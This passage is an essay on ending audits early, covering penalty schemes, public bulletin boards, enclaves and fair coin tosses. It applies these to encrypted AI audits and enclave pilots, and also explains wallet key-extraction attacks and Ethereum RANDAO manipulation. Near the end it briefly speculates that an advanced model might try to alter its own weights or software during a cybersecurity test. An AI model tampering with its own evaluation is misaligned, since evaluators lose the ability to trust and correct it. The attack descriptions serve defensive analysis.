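Baum and colleagues combine puzzles with deposits in *CRAFT* for this reason. They argue that the penalty can reflect a party's expected gain from cheating instead of its worst-case gain, because the party has to decide whether to abort before it sees the output. The table suggests that this makes the required deposit much smaller for a developer that expects to pass, but only slightly smaller for one that expects to fail. The evaluator usually doesn't know which result the developer expects, so to deter both kinds it still has to ask for nearly the full $50 million.

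If halting would itself drive away customers worth $10 million, the deposit can be $10 million smaller. If a pass is worth something, a developer that must decide whether to halt without knowing the result has more reason to finish. If an honest developer has a 1% chance of missing the deadline because of an outage, a $50 million deposit costs it $500,000 on average, which might deter it from taking part.

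In *Improvements to Secure Computation with Penalties*, the aborting party pays every other party that didn't receive the output. If an audit has several evaluators with separate verdicts, the total penalty therefore depends on how many verdicts the developer hides. Suppose each of four evaluators would receive $12.5 million if its verdict were hidden. Hiding all four would cost the developer $50 million, but hiding one bad verdict would cost only $12.5 million, which is too small a penalty if that verdict would do most of the damage.

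Choudhuri and colleagues doubt that penalties can always work, because a party may value the output so highly that no practical deposit would deter it, and sometimes nobody can put a price on the output. The loss from a failed safety test seems especially hard to estimate, because it depends on how customers, investors and regulators react. A deposit also binds only a developer that signs up. If a developer expects to fail and can decline without consequences, a well-designed penalty may only lead it to refuse the audit instead of stopping it partway.

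*CRAFT*, like the other penalty schemes it builds on, punishes cheating only in the output stage. Proving to outsiders who cheated earlier would require the less efficient protocols for publicly identifiable abort. This limit is reasonable given the developer's incentives, since nobody can know the output before the output stage.

### A verdict that opens only in public

The design by Choudhuri and colleagues achieves full fairness for any function, however many parties are corrupt, by tying decryption to a public bulletin board. Anyone can read the board or post to it, nobody can erase a post, and each post gets a receipt that nobody can forge. For the board, the researchers suggest a blockchain or Google's certificate transparency log, which records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

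The parties first run an ordinary protocol that is secure with abort. It outputs an encrypted verdict that only a receipt for a post containing a "release token" can unlock. The token consists of two random secrets, one chosen by each party. The protocol also outputs a fingerprint of each secret so that the parties can recognize the right ones later.

If the developer halts at this point and keeps the encrypted verdict to itself, it can't unlock the verdict because it doesn't know the evaluator's secret. If both sides have the encrypted verdict, they exchange secrets. The developer might then take the evaluator's secret and withhold its own. It would have the complete token, but it also needs a receipt to read the verdict, and to get one it has to post the token on a public board. The evaluator then copies the token and the receipt from the board and unlocks its own copy of the verdict.

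The receipt counts only if the post appears within a fixed window. Without this cut-off, the developer could wait until the evaluator had given up watching the board. A long window would still give a developer that holds both secrets time to run more private tests before deciding whether to post. If it doesn't post, neither side learns the verdict. This is an improvement on the puzzles, which let a developer that stops before learning the verdict read it afterwards.

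Most runs don't need to use the board. The first protocol can also output a second copy of the verdict, encrypted with an ordinary key that is split into shares between the two sides. After exchanging the secrets for the token, they exchange these key shares and read the verdict directly. If one side stops during this last exchange, the other already has the token and can use the board.

The hard part is building encryption that a receipt can unlock. Witness encryption is one solution. It locks a message with a mathematical statement, and anyone who has a proof of the statement can open it. In 2017, Choudhuri and colleagues considered the known constructions too inefficient for practical use, so this version of their protocol showed only that the idea was possible. Their practical version gives each party an enclave that holds the decryption key and uses it only when it receives a valid token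 and receipt.

These extra assumptions affect only fairness. If someone breaks the enclaves, the first protocol still keeps the weights and prompts secret, but the developer could extract the key from its own enclave and read the verdict alone. It could also read the verdict alone if the board's operator gave it a valid receipt without showing the post to anyone else. An organization that runs the board by itself is therefore in a position similar to the arbiter's, though it never handles the verdict.

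### Enclaves with clocks

Enclaves alone do not guarantee fairness, because their owners control the messages that go in and out. Pass, Shi and Tramèr, in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, prove that Cleve's limit still applies if the enclaves have no trustworthy clock. With trustworthy clocks, whether fairness is possible depends on how many parties have an enclave.

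If both parties have enclaves, they can compute any function with a slightly relaxed form of fairness: when a corrupt party learns the output in round *r*, the honest party learns it by round 2*r*. The two enclaves exchange the inputs over an encrypted channel and compute the output, but each withholds it from its owner until a timer expires. Both timers start out very long. The enclaves then take turns sending each other acknowledgments, and each acknowledgment halves the timer of the enclave that receives it.

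With a timer of 2^30 seconds, the initial wait is about 34 years, and 30 halvings reduce it to one second. If the developer cuts the connection when its own enclave is due to release the verdict after 2^12 seconds (about 68 minutes), the evaluator's enclave will release it after at most 2^13 seconds (about two hours and 17 minutes). If the developer cuts the connection at the beginning, both sides have to wait for decades. The developer can therefore still stop the audit in practice, but only without knowing the result.

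Choudhuri and colleagues criticize this protocol because the party that quits controls how long the other has to wait. An hour's delay could decide an auction, but it would matter much less in most audits unless somebody traded on the result in the meantime. A more serious drawback is that the developer's weights must enter an enclave on a machine the evaluator owns. Pass and colleagues note that many known secure processors leak information through side channels such as the timing of memory access. In the bulletin-board design, the weights never enter the evaluator's enclave.

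If only one party has an enclave, fairness is impossible in general, even with a clock. The other party runs ordinary software, so timers do not constrain it. It can simulate any wait the protocol requires and get its output immediately.

A fair coin toss is still possible with one enclave. Suppose the developer hosts the enclave, which tosses a coin, sends the result to the evaluator in round 3 and shows it to the developer in round 4. The developer can block the message in round 3, but it doesn't yet know the result, and the evaluator then tosses its own coin. This works because the evaluator's coin is just as random as the enclave's. An evaluator can't replace a missing verdict, so a developer that blocked the message would learn the verdict in round 4 and the evaluator wouldn't.

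The enclave could instead wait for a signed receipt from the evaluator before showing the verdict to the developer. But the evaluator could then read the verdict and refuse to sign, so the run would be fair only if the evaluator were honest, as in Goldwasser and Lindell's partial fairness.

### Making the quitter worse off

Cleve's theorem concerns a party that can influence a coin in any direction, including one it dislikes. Game-theoretic fairness is a weaker requirement. Thyagarajan, Wu and Soni (2024) define it to mean that no group of parties should have an incentive to depart from the protocol.

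With two parties, removing the advantage of stopping is easy. If the evaluator in the simple coin toss records a 0 after every halt, a developer that wants a 1 gains nothing by halting. *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss* (Chung, Guo and colleagues, 2018) traces this idea to Blum. The rule that a halted audit counts as a "fail" applies the same principle.

With more parties, the result depends on which outcome each party prefers. Suppose a developer and three evaluators toss a coin to choose between two secret sets of prompts, A and B. The developer prefers A and all three evaluators prefer B. In the protocol by Chung and colleagues, everyone commits to a random bit. The developer opens its commitment first, and then the evaluators open theirs. If any evaluator doesn't, A is chosen. Otherwise, the exclusive or of all the opened bits decides between A and B.

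The developer can't gain by quitting, because it has to act before it sees the evaluators' bits, and those bits still produce a random result if it quits. If an evaluator quits, the developer gets the set it wants. No group, even one that includes the developer, can raise its members' total expected payoff by cheating. Chung and colleagues call this cooperative-strategy-proof fairness and prove that it is possible when all parties but one want the same outcome.

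If at least two parties prefer each outcome, this guarantee becomes impossible, even against parties who can cheat only by quitting. A weaker guarantee, that no group can make all its members better off by cheating, is always possible. The parties choose one representative for each outcome, and those two toss the coin using Blum's method. The representatives can't both gain from cheating together, because they want opposite results. But the developer could pay the evaluators' representative to lose on purpose, and the weaker guarantee doesn't account for such payments.

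Chung and colleagues also consider guaranteeing that an honest party's expected payoff doesn't fall even if everyone else conspires against it. This is possible when all parties but one agree and cheaters can only quit, but not when cheaters can also send false messages. The theory is therefore less useful to an evaluator who worries mainly about being the victim of a conspiracy than to a designer who wants to remove the motive for one.

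Designing these protocols requires knowing what each party wants. In the model of *A Complete Characterization of Game-Theoretic Fair, Multi-Party Coin Toss*, each player publicly states a preference for one side and receives a payoff of 1 if that side wins and 0 if it loses. Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences*, allow more varied preferences but prove an impossibility result for parties that split their bets between the two sides.

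A developer that prefers set A may not want to reveal this, since evaluators would then learn where its model is weak. Branco, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretically Fair Distributed Coin Tossing With Private Preferences*, have a certifying authority authenticate each party's preference and publish only aggregate statistics. The parties communicate through an anonymous channel, so their actions don't reveal who holds which preference. Every honest party receives a coin, and if a group cheats, the resulting coin lowers that group's expected payoff.

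All of this work concerns coin tosses, where any result is acceptable as long as nobody has gained by manipulating it. It could help an audit choose its prompts, but it can't supply a missing verdict. The certifying authority would also find it hard to confirm that a developer prefers set A without running its own tests on the model, because that preference is based on the developer's private tests.

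## Aborts observed in deployed cryptographic systems

Cryptocurrency systems already run protocols in which a party can stop early or make a run fail, often with large sums at stake. Some digital wallets split a signing key between devices, and researchers showed in 2023 that several of these wallets could leak the key because they ignored failed runs. The Ethereum blockchain lets some participants withhold a random number after seeing how it would affect them, but studies have found no sign that they do so regularly.

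### Wallets that ignored failed signatures

A cryptocurrency wallet holds a secret key that signs payments, and anyone who steals the key can take the money. Many providers therefore split the key into shares, typically one on the customer's phone and one on the provider's server. The two devices use secure computation to sign each payment together without combining their shares.

In Yehuda Lindell's popular 2017 two-party signing protocol, the phone sends the server an encrypted partial signature. The server decrypts it, completes the signature and checks that it is valid. Lindell instructed the parties to stop signing if the check ever fails, and pointed out that the pattern of successes and failures might otherwise leak bits of the key. *Practical Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading MPC Wallets* (Makriyannis, Yomtov and Galansky, 2024) demonstrated a working attack based on this leak.

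The attack is a case of selective failure. A thief who controls the phone sends a malformed message that leads to a valid signature only if a chosen bit of the server's share is 0. The thief sees whether the payment goes through, uses the result to prepare the next message, and learns the whole share after 256 attempts. According to Fireblocks' *Lindell17 Abort Vulnerability Technical Report*, about 200 attempts are enough if the thief finds the remaining bits by trial and error. If the phone completes the signatures instead, a thief who controls the server can attack the phone in the same way.

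Makriyannis and colleagues tried the attack on their own account with the wallet provider ZenGo and recovered the server's share after 256 signatures. They found no safe implementation of Lindell's protocol. Five vendors or open-source libraries were vulnerable, including ZenGo and Coinbase's Wallet as a Service. Both companies fixed the flaw and told Fireblocks that they had checked and found no exploited wallets. This is only moderately reassuring because, as Fireblocks acknowledges in *Welcome to the BitForge Status Checker*, nobody could detect a stolen key until the thief moved the money.

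The researchers work for Fireblocks, which sells a competing wallet, but they published code that lets others check the attack. In August 2023, Fireblocks announced this flaw and flaws in another family of protocols, GG18 and GG20, under the name BitForge. The "more than 15" affected providers and projects in the announcement therefore include many that didn't use Lindell's protocol.

Stopping at the first failure would prevent only some of the attacks on that second family. It would prevent one that needs about a million signatures for each honest party, almost all of them invalid. Another needs only 16 signatures and can run without any failures. A separate attack on a protocol by the wallet provider BitGo needed just one signature. BitGo had left out all the zero-knowledge proofs, so its protocol was secure only against semi-honest parties. A wallet or an audit can therefore leak its secrets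 in runs that appear to succeed, even if it responds correctly to every failure.

The companies that carried on after a failed signature had a practical reason, since a wallet that locks after one failure can trap its owner's money even if the cause was a software bug. An attacker could also lock the wallet by changing a single bit of one message. Makriyannis and colleagues therefore consider Lindell's instruction somewhat unrealistic, and recommend that the phone attach a zero-knowledge proof that its message is well formed. The server can then reject a bad message before decrypting it, so the rejection reveals nothing about the server's share.

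*Don't overextend your Oblivious Transfer* (Trail of Bits, 2023) describes a flaw in unnamed threshold signature software. The software used oblivious transfer, in which a receiver secretly picks one of a sender's values. Because this is slow, the parties run a slow set-up once and reuse it for many faster transfers. A cheating receiver can learn a few bits of the sender's set-up secret from whether a consistency check fails. These methods were designed so that one run leaks too little to matter, but their descriptions didn't clearly explain what to do with the set-up after a failed check. If the parties keep reusing it, the cheater eventually learns the whole secret and can work out the signing key.

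Trail of Bits recommends discarding the set-up with a participant that has tried to cheat. Yet most of the public libraries it examined gave only an error like "correlation check failed" and no advice on what to do next. Only one library warned that a failed check might be an attack and that users should not run the protocol again.

An audit that uses a garbled circuit would have the same weakness if the two sides reused one set-up for many runs. Here the developer would be at risk, because the evaluator receives the keys for its prompts by oblivious transfer. An evaluator that recovered the developer's set-up secret could get both keys for every bit of its prompts, then run the test on prompts of its choice without the developer's consent. Twenty failed runs may reveal very little of a 1,000-prompt test or a large model, but a few hundred can reveal an entire cryptographic key, which may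 protect everything else.

### What to do after a failure

Identifiable abort is an alternative to locking the wallet or ignoring the failure, at least when more than two parties sign. The signing protocol with "vindicating release" and LaTSEC can both identify who caused a failed signature, and the first also lets the parties try again, even with the cheater. Retrying with the cheater is compatible with the advice from Trail of Bits only if the failed attempt revealed nothing useful, as in protocols designed for such retries.

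In a two-party wallet, a malformed message received by the server must have come from the phone, so identification adds little. The server still needs a rule for when it can safely continue. Fireblocks advises providers to record invalid signatures separately from time-outs, because an invalid signature should never occur without an attack or a serious bug. An audit agreement could likewise allow the parties to resume after a time-out but require a new set-up, and perhaps an investigation, after a failed check.

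Standards could make such rules harder to overlook. The BitForge researchers presented their work at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency (*Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading Wallets*, 2023). Trail of Bits hoped that NIST's call for threshold schemes would lead to proper specifications, because academic papers usually lack the detail that programmers need. A useful specification for identifiable abort would have to cover both how to find out who cheated and what the parties should do next.

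### How validators can influence Ethereum's random numbers

Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, and 32 slots make up an epoch. The protocol assigns each slot to one validator, a participant that has deposited, or "staked", at least 32 units of Ethereum's currency. It chooses validators at random, with probability proportional to their stake, using a running random number called the RANDAO. A validator earns a reward if it publishes a block of transactions in its slot.

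Each Ethereum block includes the validator's signature on the current epoch number, and the protocol mixes a hash of this signature into the RANDAO. A validator has only one valid signature per epoch, so it can't search for a better one, but it can skip its block and leave the RANDAO unchanged. The validator with the last slot of an epoch can calculate both results, see how many slots each would give it in a later epoch, and pick the better one. An operator that controls the last *k* slots can choose among 2^*k* results. Cleve's theorem on coin tossing relies on the same kind of early exit, but here the validator loses a block reward each time it skips.

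Suppose an operator with 20% of the stake controls only the last slot. Whether it publishes or skips its block, the result gives it 6.4 slots on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. It loses one slot by skipping, so it gains only if the other result gives it at least two more slots, which happens about a third of the time. Having the choice adds roughly 0.8 slots on average, and the operator has it in one epoch out of five. It therefore gains about 0.16 slots per epoch, an increase of 2% to 3%.

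Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, calculated the best strategy, which also uses longer runs of final slots and accounts for future chances to manipulate. This strategy raises the gain to 3.4% for an operator with 20% of the stake. Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues (2025), in *Forking the RANDAO*, added a more aggressive method called forking, in which the operator builds a block in secret and later uses it to push someone else's block off the chain. The table shows the share of slots an operator can get with each method.

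| Share of stake | Withholding only | Withholding and forking |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.05% | 5.05% |
| 10% | 10.19% | 10.19% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 20.96% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 32.84% |
| 40% | 42.62% | 47.49% |

In these figures, every slot has the same value. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) considers rewards that depend on which slots an operator gets. In one of its models, five or more blocks in a row earn a bonus worth ten ordinary blocks, for example because they allow the operator to manipulate a price. An operator with 30% of the stake can then increase its income by about 10% through withholding, compared with about 5% when all blocks are worth the same. The researchers chose the bonus for illustration and note that profits from controlling several blocks in a row are currently weak on Ethereum.

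An operator might also care about one particular slot, such as the one in which a valuable sale begins. *RANDAO target slot attack analysis* (Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy) reports that a large enough attacker that also uses forking can secure virtually any future slot. Withholding may therefore sometimes be worth much more than the small average gains in the table.

### Whether operators withhold

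Large operators have had opportunities to gain slots by skipping blocks. Wahrstätter (2023), in *Selfish Mixing and RANDAO Manipulation*, examined an epoch in which Lido, the largest staking operation, held the last eight slots and could have chosen among 256 results. Lido published all eight blocks and later received seven slots. By skipping four of the blocks, it could have received 16, a net gain of five after subtracting the four skipped slots. But Lido consists of about 30 independent operators, who would have had to coordinate. Coinbase controls its validators directly. Counting only epochs in which Coinbase held at least the last two slots, Wahrstätter estimated that it could have gained seven slots in one week of July 2023, when it could expect about 3,528.

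Nagy and colleagues looked for manipulation in data from September 2022 to October 2024, when Lido had 47,694 opportunities to withhold blocks. They counted 12,883 occasions when Lido published all its blocks even though skipping at least one would have been more profitable. For Coinbase, they counted 4,954.

They also tested whether operators received suspiciously good results. If an operator withheld whenever publishing would give it few slots, it would have unusually many slots after the epochs in which it published everything. None of the seven operators tested had results significantly different from chance, although Bitcoin Suisse came close (p = 0.055).

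A second test covered epochs in which an operator had missed at least one of its final slots. An operator that missed them on purpose should have received more slots than average afterwards. Lido had 80 such epochs and received 746 slots, compared with about 752 expected by chance. Coinbase had 71 and received 222, compared with about 228. An operator with Lido's stake should end up with about two more slots than average each time it skips one block for profit. Even in a sample this small, 80 deliberate cases would have given Lido about 160 extra slots, far outside the range of chance, though a dozen deliberate cases could have escaped notice.

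The small number of missed blocks is strong evidence against routine manipulation by Lido. Even if Lido had missed a block deliberately in all 80 epochs, it would have used fewer than 1% of its profitable opportunities. Across the whole network, Alpturer and Weinberg saw no significant rise in missed blocks near the end of epochs. Nagy and colleagues found two cases in which Lido pushed another validator's block off the chain and later received eight slots instead of seven, but these could easily be accidents.

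None of this explains why operators hold back. The gain is small, and they may not have bothered to write the software. Wahrstätter argues that others could detect large-scale manipulation and would probably respond with "social slashing", in which the community agrees to destroy the offender's stake. Nagy and colleagues doubt that a decentralized community could easily agree on or enforce such a punishment. The risk to their reputation may deter operators more, particularly a company such as Coinbase that depends on customers' trust.

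### How far the Ethereum evidence applies to audits

An audit could copy two features of Ethereum. Everyone can see which validator missed its slot, as everyone could see a missing message on a public board. And a validator that withholds its contribution gets no second draw, because the chain moves on without it. An audit that recorded every halt publicly and did not automatically grant another run would likewise make stopping less attractive.

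Alpturer and colleagues also propose a penalty that an audit could adapt. The fine for a missed block rises toward the end of the epoch, when withholding is most useful, and rises further if the operator misses several blocks. They calculate that, for operators with 5% to 10% of the stake, a large enough fine makes honest publishing almost exactly as profitable as the best alternative. Honest small operators miss 1% to 2% of their slots by accident, but these misses are spread throughout the epoch, so most incur little or no fine. An audit agreement could similarly set a small fine for halting before anyone can read the verdict and a much larger one for halting afterwards.

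However, a developer may have a much stronger incentive to halt an audit. A large Ethereum operator has thousands of chances to withhold, each worth only a slot or two, while a developer may have one chance to hide a failure that would cost it $50 million. Systematic withholding on Ethereum is also detectable because it is repeated, even though any single missed block could be an accident. Halting one audit leaves no such pattern, so the operators' restraint is weak evidence that developers would show the same restraint.

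## AI audit protocols and pilots: who holds the power to halt

None of the main designs for encrypted AI audits can force a developer to finish the audit. They differ in what the developer knows when it stops and what the evaluator is left with. In some designs, the developer computes the result itself and can withhold a bad one. In others, only the evaluator receives the result, so a developer that wants to hide a failure has to stop the audit on a guess that it will fail. Two pilots that used enclaves also raise the question of who can switch off the machine.

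### Results that only the regulator sees

Segal, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data*, designed a test for non-discrimination that gives the developer no output. Suppose a developer has a secret model that predicts loan defaults, and a regulator has secret examples of borrowers from several groups. They run a secure computation that measures the model's error rate for each group, checks whether the gap between groups is small enough, and hashes the model. The regulator receives the hash and one bit, "pass" or "fail". If the model passed, the regulator signs the hash and sends the signature to the developer as a certificate.

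Clients then check the certificate every time they use the model. A client enters its data into another secure computation with the developer and receives a prediction and the hash of the model that produced it. If the regulator hasn't signed that hash, the client rejects the prediction.

The developer can refuse the test beforehand or leave during the run, but it can't leave knowing the verdict, because only the regulator receives the protocol's output. The developer learns of a failure when no certificate arrives, and by then the regulator already knows, so there is no third stopping point at which the developer alone knows the result.

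The computation outputs the model's hash together with the verdict, so if the developer halts early, the regulator has no record of which model was being audited. The developer could return with a different model and claim it was the same one. This would be easy to prevent if the developer published a commitment to the model before the run.

Once the regulator has the verdict, nothing in the protocol makes a failure public. The framework also allows many regulators, and each client agrees with the developer on whose certificate to use. A developer that fails with one regulator could therefore try another. Sharing the hashes of failed models among regulators would not reliably prevent this, because changing a single weight produces a new hash.

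Segal and colleagues estimated the overhead rather than measuring it. In their example with 100 groups of people, the regulator needs about 6,800 examples from each group, or 680,000 encrypted predictions if nobody belongs to two groups. They had small models in mind. At the earlier figure of 197 seconds per GPT-Neo query, that many queries would take more than four years, and an accidental failure would probably interrupt a run that long. Hashing the model adds about 25% overhead to each encrypted prediction that clients later request.

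### Results that the developer computes

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system in which the developer runs the whole audit. The developer first publishes commitments to its training data and final weights, with zero-knowledge proofs that training on this data produced these weights. Anyone can then send the developer an audit question written as a program. For example, a photographer might ask whether the training data contains anything that closely resembles her pictures. The developer runs the program on the committed data and publishes the answer with a proof that anyone can check.

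Nothing compels the developer to answer. As in other zero-knowledge designs, it knows the result first, so it reaches the third stopping point almost as soon as the question arrives. If it dislikes the answer and stays silent, the photographer has only the commitments. Others may not know that she asked unless she posts the question publicly with a deadline. If three photographers ask similar questions, the developer could also answer two and ignore the third, much as it could under selective abort. The fourth stopping point disappears because the developer publishes its answer to everyone at once.

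Silence can have innocent explanations, however. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that a developer may decline to take part if the audit program would simply reveal the training data. Cost is another possible reason. They report the following prices for cloud computing:

| Audit | Cost |
|---|---|
| Estimate an item's rank in a small film recommender, to within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
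| Compare 1,020 flower photographs with a copyright holder's work | $108 |
| Retrain the film recommender with changed inputs and compare the results | $8,456 |

The copyright audit costs about ten cents per photograph. At that rate, a developer with a billion training images would pay $100 million, and it could reasonably decline. Before the developer commits to anything, the two sides could agree on the questions and on who pays, which would remove both as excuses.

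A completed audit can also mislead. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* with a model that scored over 99% on audit data its developer had seen in advance and under 30% on fresh data. The remedy is to draw the test data only after the developer has committed to its model. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) combines commitments and zero-knowledge proofs with a coin toss, so that neither side can manipulate the data for a non-discrimination audit.

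Luck and colleagues, who include three of AudiFair's designers, describe the general pattern for such audits. The developer commits to a model, receives freshly drawn test data, and proves in zero knowledge that the model passes on this data. As in ZkAudit, the developer can compute the result before writing the proof and quit if the model fails. A better coin toss for drawing the data wouldn't prevent this, because the developer quits after the data is fixed.

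AudiFair guarantees that a dishonest developer can't get a non-compliant model through the audit without the verifier detecting it. A developer that quits hasn't passed, so this guarantee alone doesn't determine what should happen after a halt. If the developer gets a newly drawn test each time it halts, it can keep quitting until it gets an easy one.

Suppose an audit of this kind draws 1,000 prompts at random and allows 20 harmful replies. A model that gives harmful replies to 3% of all prompts should fail, and it has about a 3.3% chance of passing on a single draw. With 20 draws, its chance of passing at least once is about even. The certificate from the twentieth draw would look the same as one from the first, unless it recorded the number of attempts. With 10,000 prompts and a limit of 200, the same model would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing even once in 20 draws,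 but the proof for a larger test takes more computation.

Another difficulty with the pattern that Luck and colleagues describe is that the proof can only show that a model passed. A developer whose model failed has no valid proof to send, so the evaluator cannot tell whether the model failed, the developer refused or a server crashed. With ZkAudit, by contrast, a developer can choose to prove an answer that reflects badly on it.

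If the developer halts at this stage, the evaluator gets no verdict and also loses the test data, because the developer has seen it and could train its next model on it. As a partial remedy for image models, Segal and colleagues suggest waiting until the developer has fixed its model, then altering known test images at random by rotating or cropping them, blanking out pixels or adding noise. In their experiments on three sets of images, discriminatory models still showed larger gaps between groups on the altered images than non-discriminatory models did. It is less obvious how to alter a written prompt so that a developer that has seen the original gains nothing from it.

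An audit could avoid repeated draws by using public randomness. ZkAudit already relies on a public source of time-stamped random bits to fix the order in which the developer processes its training data. The parties could use the same kind of source to draw the test data on a date announced in advance. The developer couldn't prevent the draw by quitting, and everyone could see if the proof for that date was missing. This suits a test built from public data. If the prompts must stay secret, the evaluator could commit to a large pool of them and use the random bits to choose among them.

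AudiFair is fast for small models. For a model made of 100 small decision trees, tested on 10,000 examples with ten features each, the developer needs 42 seconds to produce the proof and the verifier needs two seconds to check it. A developer that did not send the proof could hardly blame the effort of producing it, though that excuse would be much more believable for a large language model.

### The first enclave pilot

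In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested an enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test. Neither side risked real secrets, because GPT-2, an open model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential tests.

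The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the model and data into the enclave, running the evaluation and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time preparing the computation and agreeing to it. Both organizations had to review and sign all the code before the enclave would run it, so either could have stopped the evaluation by withholding its approval. In this small test, the developer had far more time to refuse the evaluation than to interrupt it.

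The enclave sent the result only to the researcher who started the evaluation, and the pilot's procedure allowed a researcher from either organization to start it. If an institute researcher starts the evaluation, the developer must decide whether to halt without seeing the result. If a researcher at the developer starts it, the developer sees the result first, and the institute depends on the developer to pass it on. The parties should therefore agree on who starts the evaluation, or at least who receives the result, before they upload anything.

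Both organizations also received a shared log of actions in the project. Such a log could help show whether a run stopped before or after the code was ready to execute, but not why someone withheld approval. The developer may have a legitimate objection to the evaluator's code.

### Testing Gemini in an enclave

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a test in which both sides had something to protect. The model was Google DeepMind's small, proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it with AILuminate prompts from a reserve that no model had processed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute tested it separately with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

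According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the replies. In their technical report on the Gemini tests, Trask and colleagues write that AVERI decrypted the replies and had its own staff grade them. No score existed until AVERI had done this. If the enclave worked as intended, Google could have stopped AVERI's test because it predicted a certain score or objected to the terms, but not because of the actual score.

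Google had a chance to object to the terms. As in 2024, the enclave runs code only after both parties have uploaded their secrets and then approved the code. Either party may hide parts of its code from the other if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. An evaluator could hide its grading code this way so that the developer can't guess the subject of the test from it and then refuse approval.

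Trask and colleagues don't say which party launched the enclave for the Gemini tests and so could turn it off. This may not matter much, because the machine ran on Google Cloud, and Google could presumably have cut the power even if AVERI had launched the enclave and paid for it.

Google was the developer and the cloud provider, and its services also signed and verified the attestation of the enclave's software. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this required more trust in Google. AVERI also could not inspect everything the enclave ran, because rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation.

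These weaknesses affect the power to halt as well as secrecy. If Google's service had attested to a machine that Google could read, Google could have graded the replies during the run and halted it if too many were harmful. Nothing indicates that this happened, but the attestation must be sound to prevent Google from halting a run because of its results.

Encryption might also leave a smaller clue, the size of the replies. A model often gives a short reply when it refuses a harmful request, but may write several pages when it complies. Whoever carries the encrypted replies might therefore learn something from their total size about how often the model refused. The enclave could hide this by padding every reply to the same length.

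A future audit could separate Google's three roles and let the evaluator or a standards body launch the enclave. The 2024 pilot came closer to separating them, because it used Microsoft's cloud and attestation services from Microsoft and NVIDIA, none of which belonged to Anthropic. The developer could hand over the power to turn off the enclave without revealing its weights, because that power gives no access to the data inside. The developer would still have to trust the hardware, and it might worry about side channels if the evaluator owned the machine instead of renting it from a cloud provider.

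The model may cause some halts. Trask and colleagues speculate that an advanced model might try to change its weights or the software around it during a cybersecurity test. They expect the enclave's hash would then no longer match the attestation, and the machine would stop at once. If so, the evaluator would need a way to tell this halt from an ordinary shutdown, because it would be an important finding if the model tried to tamper with its own test.

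Both pilots show that two organizations can complete such a test, but they provide little evidence about what a developer would do if it expected a damaging result. Anthropic had no reason to stop a test of GPT-2 on five rows of data. Google volunteered to demonstrate a new method and helped write the technical report. Neither the report nor Google's announcement gives Gemini's score, so they don't show whether the company let a bad result through.

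### The designs side by side

In every design, the developer can refuse before it commits to or uploads a model, and the evaluator then learns only that the developer refused. The table shows what happens at later stopping points.

| Design | Developer stops before any result exists | Only the developer knows the result | Evaluator knows the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's test (2020) | Regulator has no verdict and no hash of the model | Cannot happen if the protocol is secure | A developer that failed gets no certificate but can try another regulator |
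| ZkAudit (2024) | Evaluator has the commitments; this stage is very short | Evaluator has the commitments and an unanswered question | Everyone has the answer |
| Coin toss and proof, as in AudiFair (2026) | Evaluator has a commitment and can still draw a fresh test | Evaluator has a commitment and a test that the developer has seen | Evaluator has a proof that the model passed |
| First enclave pilot (2024) | Evaluator has a log of the steps so far | Possible if the developer's researcher started the run | Publication depends on what the parties agreed |
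| Gemini tests (2026) | Evaluator has no replies, but its prompts stay secret | Should not happen if the attestation is sound | Publication depends on what the parties agreed |

One advantage of the enclave is that the evaluator can reuse its prompts if the developer halts, because the developer has never seen them. In an audit with a coin toss and a proof, the evaluator has to find new data after a halt, so a developer that halts repeatedly can make the audit expensive.

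### No certificate, no claim

Clients in Segal and colleagues' design reject the predictions of any model that lacks a certificate, regardless of why it is missing. An audit scheme could generalize this rule by allowing a developer to say that a model passed only if the developer can show a valid certificate for that exact model.

The rule's main advantage is that nobody has to investigate a halt. A developer has no certificate whether it refused, quit, failed or had a server crash, so the evaluator doesn't have to prove who stopped the run or what they knew at the time. The rule is also more lenient than recording every halt as a "fail", because an honest developer that loses its connection can ask for another run without first having to prove it did nothing wrong.

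The more a developer needs the certificate, the more the rule deters it from halting. If none of its competitors has a certificate, a developer that halts is no worse off than they are. In Segal and colleagues' design, clients can enforce the rule automatically, but only because every prediction is a secure computation that reveals the model's hash. Segal and colleagues say their framework makes sense only in this setting. Someone who uses a chatbot through an ordinary website doesn't receive this hash, so a law or a purchasing contract would have to enforce the rule instead. Even then, the developer could avoid the word "passed" and advertise the results of its own private tests.

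A missing certificate is also weak evidence that a model is unfair. Segal and colleagues tested a model that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Its error rates for two ethnic groups differed by only 1.2 percentage points, well within the limit of 5, but it didn't qualify for a certificate because there were too few test photographs to be confident about the gap. Their formula required about 7,000 photographs from each group, and the smaller group had only about 2,300.

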